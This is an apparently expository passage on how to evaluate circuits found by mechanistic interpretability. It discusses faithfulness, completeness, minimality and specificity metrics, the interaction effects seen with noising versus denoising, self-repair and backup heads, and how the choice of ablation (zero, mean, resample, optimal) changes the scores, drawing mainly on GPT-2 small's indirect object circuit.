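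Accuracy is the coarsest measure. If the circuit's logit difference fell from 3.22 to 0.1, the circuit would still choose "Mary", so its accuracy would not change, but its logit difference score would be 3%.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the network's full output distribution with the circuit's. If p is the network's probability for a word and q is the circuit's, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all words. It is sensitive to any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift from "the" to "a". It also has no upper limit, so it can't be read as a fraction unless the researcher divides it by the empty network's divergence from the full network.

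Papers use different names for these measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the KL divergence "faithfulness" and the circuit's accuracy "sufficiency", while *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both as measures of faithfulness. Two papers can therefore report the faithfulness of the same circuit using quantities that can't be converted into each other.

### The right answer or the network's answer

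Most of these measures give a circuit a higher score for doing the task well, but a circuit is meant to explain the network, which sometimes gets the task wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead measures the distance between the network's output and the circuit's on each prompt, then averages these distances. In the two-prompt example above, the average distance is about 1, which shows the errors that cancelled out in the 99.8% score.

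Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes. They split prompts by whether the network answers them correctly, then measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network in each group. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts from the indirect object task. They tested the 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods.

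With averages as replacement values, the circuits agreed with the network on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit had a normalised score of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the network's errors. The test has only two possible answers, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the correct name.

An average over all prompts could hardly reveal that a circuit fails to explain the network's mistakes. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the network 99.1% of the time and explain none of them. Comparing the whole output distribution did not solve the problem, since the automated methods searched for circuits with a low KL divergence from the network and still missed most of its errors.

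Circuits may do worse on the network's errors simply because those errors are close calls. If the two names' logits are nearly equal, a small inaccuracy in the circuit will flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the network gave by similarly small margins. On a set of hard science questions, one circuit in a Llama model agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is below its 54.9% agreement on errors. Small margins therefore explain some of the results, but not those on the indirect object task, where every circuit still did worse on errors than on correct answers with similar margins.

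They also showed that the errors the circuit failed to reproduce have identifiable causes. They added 63 attention outputs, each from one head at one word position, to the 26-head circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the network's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same size and structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

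Some of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to", the circuit again predicted the right name on 107 of 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit does not account for this influence, and readers could not tell from its score of 0.956 that the influence exists.

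The pattern did not hold on a task that involved completing documentation for Python functions, where one circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately, and they consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues expected that faithfulness alone would not be enough and proposed two more criteria. The first was completeness, which requires a circuit to include everything the network uses for the task. The second toy network, Y = M + B − MB, shows why this is needed, because a circuit containing only M scores 100% on faithfulness even though B can also produce the answer.

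Their test removes the same set of components from both the circuit and the network and compares what is left. For every subset S of the circuit, the incompleteness |m(C without S) − m(N without S)| should be small. In the toy network, if S = M, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole functional groups from both the circuit and the network produced small differences between the two. A search that chose heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's logit difference. So a circuit that recovers 87% of the behaviour can still differ from the network by that much when certain heads are removed from both.

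They ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its output was only 0.1 away from the network's, a faithfulness score of 97%, so it scored higher than the full circuit despite leaving out heads known to matter. The tests with random subsets and functional groups easily showed that it was incomplete, although the two circuits did about equally badly under the search.

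Later work mostly replaces the subset test with a single experiment. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep the complement, and compute

(m(K) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

They call this number, 1 − NIE(C)/TE, completeness. Its ideal value is 0, because none of the effect should remain once the circuit is removed. For M, completeness is 17% in the first toy network and 100% in the second. Circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to both ideal values on a test of subject–verb agreement.

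This version takes little compute, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* prefers it because a small sample of subsets can give unreliable results. But it is weaker, because a complement can fail at the task on its own and still contain components that affect the network's answer, particularly ones that oppose it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) mentions that a faithful circuit can miss such inhibiting components.

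The other criterion, minimality, requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if removing it changes the output after some other set of heads has been removed. This allows for backups, so both M and B belong in the circuit for the second toy network. All 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference.

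Some behaviours may have no small circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* finds a circuit of 189 heads, none of which contributes more than 0.2 to the answer's total score of 1.3. Other papers use "minimality" to mean only size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines it as the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit keeps, which does not show whether the circuit needs each edge.

### Specificity

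A circuit might pass all these tests because it contains components that the network needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore measured two more properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one prompt to the next, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

The researchers studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of the network's parts that an automated method rated most important. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They set the circuit's parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts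 and once with individual neurons, using two rating methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's important parts that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

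Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were stable but barely specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific but hardly recurred from prompt to prompt. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so these circuits mattered to the network. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. A good completeness value is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains one particular task.

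Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Zeroing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros. They also point out that a network may solve different tasks with the same general-purpose parts, so low specificity isn't necessarily a flaw in the method.

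That explanation does not cover another of their results, which is that the choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of heads and MLP layers they share by the number that appear in either. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

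## Why scores for single components do not add up to a circuit's score

Most methods for finding circuits score components one at a time, usually by noising each one, and then build a circuit from the highest scorers. This is unsafe because the effect of ablating a set of components isn't always the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. A component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is in its clean or corrupted state, which is the interaction (INT) defined earlier, and on which other components the researcher ablates at the same time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for each kind of dependence.

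### What makes the interaction large

Let ΔM be the change in a component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Let ΔB be the change in everything that bypasses the component, such as the earlier state of the residual stream. The later layers receive the sum of the two, and

INT = ΔM · H · ΔB

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The interaction, INT, can therefore be large only if the change of prompt moves both the component and its surroundings a long way and the later layers respond nonlinearly in that region. If the later layers just add the two contributions, INT is zero however far the component and its surroundings move.

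Suppose the stream holds one number, z = M + B, and the later layers compute Y = z + z². If M and B both go from 0 to 1, the clean output is 6, the output with only one of them on is 2, and the corrupted output is 0. Then NIE = 4, PIE = 2 and INT = 2, so half of the NIE is interaction. If the prompts are more alike and M and B only go from 0 to 0.1, the three outputs are 0.24, 0.11 and 0. Then NIE = 0.13, PIE = 0.11 and INT = 0.02, so interaction is only 15% of the NIE.

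Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects INT for six heads from the indirect object circuit. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They then ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE on several tasks and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

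| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The same names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

When the two prompts are similar, it hardly matters whether patching is done by noising or denoising. But when one prompt has three new names, the two methods give almost unrelated lists of important heads in GPT-2 medium.

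Component scores mostly do add up in compiled benchmark models. Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into transformer weights, stores each of the program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these models because the right answer is known, but a method can do well on them without having to handle the interactions that occur in trained networks.

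### From single effects to sets

For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

loss from noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

In the first toy network, Y = 2M + B + 3MB, noising M lowers Y by 5 and noising B lowers it by 4, but noising both lowers it by only 6. The cross-interaction is −3 because each single effect includes the 3 units that need both components. In the second, Y = M + B − MB, noising either component alone leaves Y unchanged and noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In both networks, the cross-interaction and INT have opposite signs. This is always true when a network has only two components, but in a larger one the two quantities can vary separately, because INT compares a component with everything else at once.

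The theorem for larger sets adds a term for every group:

loss from noising a set = sum of the single NIEs + sum of xINT over every pair, triple and larger group in the set

Each group's term is what remains of its effect after subtracting the terms for all the smaller groups inside it, so testing pairs is not always enough. Suppose three components can each produce the answer alone. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every single-component effect and every pairwise term is zero, but removing all three eliminates the behaviour. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit form 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and tens of millions of larger groups.

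A faithfulness score depends on the loss from noising the complement, so all the interactions among the complement's components affect it. A researcher can discard a hundred heads because each has a negligible NIE, then find that discarding them together destroys the behaviour.

Scores for single components can also undercount the effect of MLP layers. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how strongly the network prefers later years to earlier ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this preference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

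Adding up single-component scores can also overcount. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Ablating two of its first-layer heads separately does damage that sums to 2.244, but ablating them together does only 0.732. The paper calls this redundancy, partly because the two heads are very similar. In the toy networks, however, ablating true substitutes together does more damage than the sum of ablating them separately, which suggests a different reading. A shortfall this large would be expected if later layers need both heads at once, because losing either one would already do most of the damage.

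Ablating a group of components can change an answer that no single ablation changes, even if the components do not interact. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, using images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any single head was not enough to produce the change. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. But an answer changes only when the logit margin crosses a threshold, and single ablations still moved that margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so many small effects that simply add up could give the same result.

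### Adding up the circuit in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues publish the effect of each of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, measured with three new names in the corrupted prompts. Summing these effects within each group of heads gives the following totals, in units of logit difference.

| Group | Sum of PIEs | Sum of INTs | Sum of NIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 4.48 | −4.28 | 0.20 |
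| Backup name movers | 1.07 | −0.62 | 0.45 |
| Negative name movers | −2.46 | 0.39 | −2.08 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.56 | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| Duplicate token heads | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Induction heads | 0.03 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Previous token heads | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All 26 heads | 3.51 | 2.15 | 5.66 |

Noising all 26 heads at once lowers the metric by 4.75, not 5.66, so the cross-interactions within the circuit sum to −0.91. This sum is small because much larger terms with opposite signs mostly cancel. The 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head contribute −3.49, and the eight pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover contribute +2.62.

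The theorem also applies to the circuit and its complement as two large components. The loss is 3.68 from noising all heads, 4.75 from noising the circuit, and 1.44 from noising its complement. The cross-interaction is the first loss minus the other two, which is −2.52 when computed from the unrounded losses.

While the circuit is intact, the heads outside it help, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is noised, those heads push the network towards the wrong name, and noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08. These two effects differ by 2.52. The reversal is common across the prompts, since noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

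The cross-interaction also explains why the circuit accounted for 61% of the effect when the researcher kept it and 129% when the researcher removed it. Let T be the loss from noising all heads, C the circuit and K the complement. Then

share by removal − share by retention = NIE(C)/T − (1 − NIE(K)/T) = −xINT(C, K)/T

which is 2.52/3.68, or 68 percentage points. If the circuit and complement did not interact, the two tests would give the same percentage. One could average them and report 95%, which looks reassuring but describes neither experiment.

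### What the interactions show about each group

Patching in only one direction can be misleading, as the name movers show. Head 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads by PIE (2.575) but twelfth by NIE (0.294), because other heads also supply the name in a clean run. Its INT is −2.281. Head 9.6 ranks second by PIE, but its NIE is −0.473, the third lowest in the network. A researcher who only noised heads would conclude that head 9.6 harms performance on the task.

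The early heads show the reverse. Previous token head 4.11 has an NIE of 0.451 and a PIE of 0.001, so its contribution is almost entirely interaction. Duplicate token and induction heads follow the same pattern. These heads help the network detect and use a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has none. Restoring one head there has almost no effect, because the other heads in the chain are still processing the corrupted prompt. S-inhibition head 8.6 has the highest NIE of any head, 1.214, and a PIE slightly below zero.

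Negative name movers lower the logit difference under both kinds of patching, but how much they lower it depends on other heads. Noising head 8.6 beforehand roughly halves their effect. The NIE of head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of head 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Noising all three name movers makes head 10.7 raise the logit difference instead, with an NIE of +0.27.

INT alone can't separate these cases. Both the duplicate token heads and the negative name movers have positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Four of the backup heads resemble name movers and have negative INT, which suggests that they stand in for the name movers. If so, their NIE should rise when the name movers are removed, but for three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) it barely changes. The NIE of head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, rises from 0.05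 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). A negative INT is evidence that another part of the network can do a head's job, but it doesn't identify which part.

### Closer prompts and other rankings

The simplest way to shrink the interaction is to choose prompts that are more alike. On the indirect object task, swapping the two names instead of introducing three new ones brings the NIE and PIE rankings almost into agreement. But this comparison also misses the components that depended on the interaction, so it can't show where the network detects a repeated name. With the names swapped, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with three new names.

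Researchers could instead keep the prompts and rank heads by PIE, which leaves out INT. This corrects the ranking of head 9.9 and moves the four backup heads that resemble name movers from places between 15 and 128 up to places 4 to 12. But it drops most of the heads at the start of the circuit. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by PIE. Neither list contains the whole circuit, so the obvious next step is to use both.

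### Combining noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two directions of patching in terms of logic gates. If a component C is active only when both A and B are (an AND gate), noising either input switches C off, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either input switches C on, but noising only one has no effect because the other keeps C active.

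*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* turns this into a search method. It adds a third type of gate, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. Researchers search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare their edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

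A search for a small, faithful circuit tends to produce an incomplete one because it drops redundant components. Suppose the output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2 and an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. The smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour keeps A1, A2 and either A3 or A4, because adding the other OR input would not improve the score. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains both A3 and A4 but only one of A1 and A2.

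It also makes the choice of half arbitrary. The paper reran three automated search methods on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which their circuits differed. The combined search gave more consistent circuits than noising alone. For one method, with 5,000 edges on the indirect object task, the average number of differing edges fell by about 510. Removing the circuits found by the combined search also reduced task performance more, as expected if they are more complete, while their faithfulness stayed about the same.

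To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing the first edge into an OR gate did little damage, while for AND gates, removing a second edge added little to the damage from the first. Inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads are backups for each other.

But the labels depend on how large the two circuits are. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. The paper chooses to make the two circuits equal in size, but nothing in the network requires this. The method also misses some kinds of gate. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. Both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, so changing either one changes the output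 in both the noising and denoising tests, and the method would label the gate an ADDER. Every test changes one component while the rest of the network is wholly clean or wholly corrupted, so the method can also miss heads that matter only when a particular few others have failed.

### Self-repair and conditional co-ablation

Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for an ablated one, as some backup heads do for the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to artificial tasks. The repair was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Some of it came from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left,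 so some self-repair may not need dedicated backup components.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the search Wang and colleagues used to find backup heads, which began by disabling the name movers. The researcher chooses a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head, the method measures how much ablating it changes the network's output, first with the primary set intact and then with the primary set ablated. It ranks heads by how much this effect grows. The growth combines the head's interactions with every subset of the primary set, but measuring it takes two runs per head instead of one run per subset.

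They also proved that no score computed for single components in the intact network can always identify a backup. Their example is in effect the second toy network, Y = M + B − MB, with an extra component that does nothing. While M is on, neither ablating B nor nudging it slightly changes the output, so methods based on gradients fail too. The researcher can distinguish B from the useless component only by removing M.

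Real backups behave somewhat like B. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

To test the ranking, Gong and colleagues measured how often a documented backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. A high score across 141 candidates still allows many errors at the top of the ranking, and on average only four of the eight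 highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. No other circuit has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues measured repair by ablating the primary set, holding each head at its normal output, and checking how much performance fell. Across four types of primary set, the correlation between the method's ranking of heads and this measure averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the primary set plus the heads the method chose did more damage than removing it plus random heads. But a gradient method that didn't use the damaged network did about as well on average. Researchers must also supply the primary set, so they can use the method to complete a circuit they have partly found but not to decide where to start.

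### Effects that need no causal order

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a treatment works through several mediators that may affect one another. Natural effects then become unwieldy. Even for two mediators in a known order, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists eight versions of the direct effect, one for each way of setting the other terms, and the order is often unknown.

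Interventional effects do not require the order of the mediators to be known. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, set each mediator to a random draw from the values it takes among similar people under a given treatment, instead of the value that one person would have had. They switch the mediators one at a time from their distribution under one treatment to their distribution under the other, and record each change. The separate effects, plus a term for the mediators' dependence on each other, sum to the joint indirect effect.

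The sum is exact, but the credit each component gets for an interaction depends on which is switched on first. In the first toy network, switching M on before B gives M an effect of 2 and B an effect of 4. Switching B on first gives B an effect of 1 and M an effect of 5. Both orders add up to 6, and the component switched on second gets the extra 3 units that appear only when both are on. Loh and colleagues treat the numbering of mediators as arbitrary and suggest repeating the analysis with different orders to see how much the effects change.

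Circuit researchers also don't need the advantage that interventional effects offer, which is that they can be estimated without observing one person under two treatments. A researcher can run the same network on both prompts. Loh and colleagues note that interventional and individual values coincide when the background information fixes the mediator exactly, and a prompt fixes a head's activation. Drawing the activation from other clean prompts instead would give head 9.9 a name from an unrelated sentence, which would test something else.

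### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, remove interactions by training. They attach a new output stage to an existing network so that every prediction passes through concepts people can recognise, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. The training penalty includes the squared difference between the effect of switching all the concepts on together and the sum of their separate effects. Any interaction that remains appears as its own term. If the training succeeds, each concept has the same effect whatever the others do, which is what someone certifying an aircraft controller would want. But these effects describe the new output stage. Someone studying how the original network reached its decisions can't train the interactions away, because they may be how that network works.

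One of Ikram and VanderWeele's medical examples supports reporting the interaction instead. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. The damage heals if the reflux stops, so it is dangerous only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. If the damage were permanent, it could cause cancer by itself, and the effect would be a pure indirect effect. A doctor would treat the two cases differently, but an analysis that removed the interaction would not show the difference.

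Vaidyanathan and colleagues favour reporting too, though they concede that a truly modular description of a component would have to account for its interactions, and that only an exhaustive search over combinations is guaranteed to capture them. They also acknowledge that the indirect object circuit is a favourable case, because its heads fall into distinct groups whose functions Wang and colleagues had already established, so the signs of INT could be checked against known roles. Where a function is spread across many components, INT values would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

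Reporting is still the better choice for a circuit's overall score because it requires no such interpretation. A researcher who has already ablated the complement only needs to ablate the circuit as well to learn how much the retention and removal shares differ. If the difference is small, the circuit's share hardly depends on which test the researcher runs. In GPT-2 small, the difference is 68 percentage points, which is larger than the 61% score.

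## How the choice of what to replace, and with what, changes the score

Researchers can test the same circuit in many ways, and its faithfulness score depends on how they do it. Miller and colleagues group the options into six choices. They found that no two of the seven published studies they compared had made all six the same way.

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test of the GPT-2 circuit |
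|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Part of the graph to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, another prompt's activation, noise | An average |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified positions |
| Direction | Noising a clean run or denoising a corrupted one | Noising |
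| Set of components | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

Researchers can noise or denoise either the circuit or its complement, which gives four possible experiments. Denoising the complement should not restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. The choice of experiment affects the score, as the gap between 61% and 129% for the GPT-2 circuit showed.

The granularity of the nodes limits what a circuit can leave out. If the nodes are whole layers, a circuit that needs one head in a 12-head layer must also keep the other 11, which may improve or worsen its performance.

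### Nodes, edges and paths

Replacing a node changes its output for every later component, while replacing an edge changes that output for only one of them, so edge replacement can test a more detailed proposal. Suppose a proposed circuit is a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds C, but in the real network C also reads from A directly. A node test leaves this direct connection intact because A and C are both in the circuit, but an edge test replaces it because the proposal doesn't include it.

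Testing edges instead of nodes can lower or raise the score. Let A be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let B copy A. If C outputs A + B, the full network gives 2 on the clean prompt. The node test also gives 2, a score of 100%, but the edge test replaces the direct connection from A to C with 0 and gives 1, a score of 50%. If C outputs 2B − A instead, the full network and the node test both give 1, but the edge test gives 2, a score of 200%, because the connection it replaces had lowered the output.

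Some proposals are too detailed even for an edge test. If A feeds B, and B feeds both C and D, a proposal might include A's influence on C through B but exclude its influence on D through B. An edge test can't check this, because B receives one value from A and passes the result to both C and D. Researchers can treat every path from input to output as separate, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That makes 26 options in each of the 12 layers, so there are 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths. Miller and colleagues tested only nodes and edges.

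Miller and colleagues argue that the test should match the claim. If researchers propose a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they propose components at particular token positions, they should ablate at those positions. Miller and colleagues think there is often no clearly correct choice of replacement value.

### What each replacement removes

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 5 on every prompt in the task and indicates that a name comes next. The second is 1 if the name is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", and the two names are equally common. On a "Mary" prompt the head outputs (5, 1), and each kind of ablation replaces this output with a different pair of values.

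| Ablation | New output | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | The name and the sign that a name comes next | Nothing |
| Mean | (5, 0) | The name | The sign that a name comes next |
| Resample, from a "John" prompt | (5, −1) | The right name, which a wrong one replaces | The sign that a name comes next |
| Noise | For example (4.2, 1.7) | Some of the precision of both numbers | Traces of both |

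Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning for most components. This head never outputs (0, 0), so the later layers receive something they never normally process. Researchers usually add noise to the token vectors at the start of the network. Miller and colleagues warn that both zero ablation and noise can produce activations far from the usual ones.

Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activations because they remove only what varies between prompts, which depends on the prompts used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the task's templates, so their averages preserve the grammar and the expectation of a name. An average over ordinary web text would remove that expectation too, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset.

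Resample ablation inserts a specific wrong value, whereas an average is more neutral. Miller and colleagues compared the two on a task in which Pythia-2.8B, a language model, names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced every activation with an average, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement pushed the network towards that other sport. The circuit that researchers had proposed for this task also scored 0% under resample ablation. Those researchers had only wanted to find where the network recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute their claim.

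The other prompt can be a random one from the task or a matched corrupted prompt. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so the replacement still carries details of the clean prompt, such as the store and the flowers. A random prompt has a different place and object. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current prompt and partial if it does. Zero, mean and random resample ablation are total, while noise and matched-prompt ablation are partial.

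### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson argue that ablation can damage the output by removing information the network was using (deletion) or by adding misleading information (spoofing). A replacement can mislead the network because it resembles another prompt or because it conflicts with what the other components provide. They consider only deletion relevant to how much a component matters.

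Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. If M is the network and M(x, a) is its output on prompt x with the component set to a, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of Loss(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

The loss measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original network's. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

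The head above shows how optimal ablation can differ from mean ablation. Suppose the later layers ignore the sign of the second number and use only its square, which is 1 for both names. The name then makes no difference to the output, so deletion should not change the output either. But mean ablation sets the second number to 0, so its square falls from 1 to 0 and the output changes. Optimal ablation can set the number to 1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged.

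No total ablation can do less damage than replacing a component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. The replacement in a total ablation doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is either one constant or a random choice among several. The average loss from a random choice is an average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the best constant's loss. Any extra damage from zero, mean or random resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

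The extra damage is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer separately on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under random resampling, 33% of the loss under mean ablation and 89% of the loss from a matched corrupted prompt. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

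The choice of replacement also affects the loss measured for whole circuits. Li and Janson used automated search to find circuits of 1,000 edges. The best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matched prompts, 62% less than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under random resampling.

Li and Janson also compared these searches with circuits found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best automated circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one on the indirect object task, and 42% less on the task of completing a later year. Under the other kinds of ablation, automated circuits with fewer edges had 70–85% less loss than the manual ones. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since careful manual work has probably captured the important parts.

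That argument assumes the hand-made circuits are nearly right, which is one of the things a faithfulness score should test. A low loss is also weak evidence, because the method chooses its constants to make the loss low. The constants can also supply information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name comes next. A score under optimal ablation measures the best the circuit can do when the rest of the network contributes only constants. This is a clear and useful quantity, but a researcher might want to measure others too.

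### Testing the GPT-2 circuit again

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for indirect object identification, changing one choice at a time. They measured the share of the full network's logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
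| Ignoring token positions instead of using the specified ones | Lower |
| Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the average logit differences | Substantially higher |
| Naming the repeated person first instead of second in the opening clause | Higher |

Wang and colleagues proposed specific edges at specific positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis is to ablate individual edges at specific positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%. Their published 87% came from a node test, which leaves in place every connection between the circuit's heads, including some that aren't part of the proposed circuit, such as the one from the previous token heads to the name movers. The edge test therefore suggests that some of the connections they left out work against the right answer, as in the 200%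 example.

If a circuit explains the behaviour completely, its score should depend little on the order of the names. "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for" have the same answer, and a person would solve both the same way. But the circuit recovered more of the logit difference on sentences like the first, a difference that is hidden when the score is averaged over both orders.

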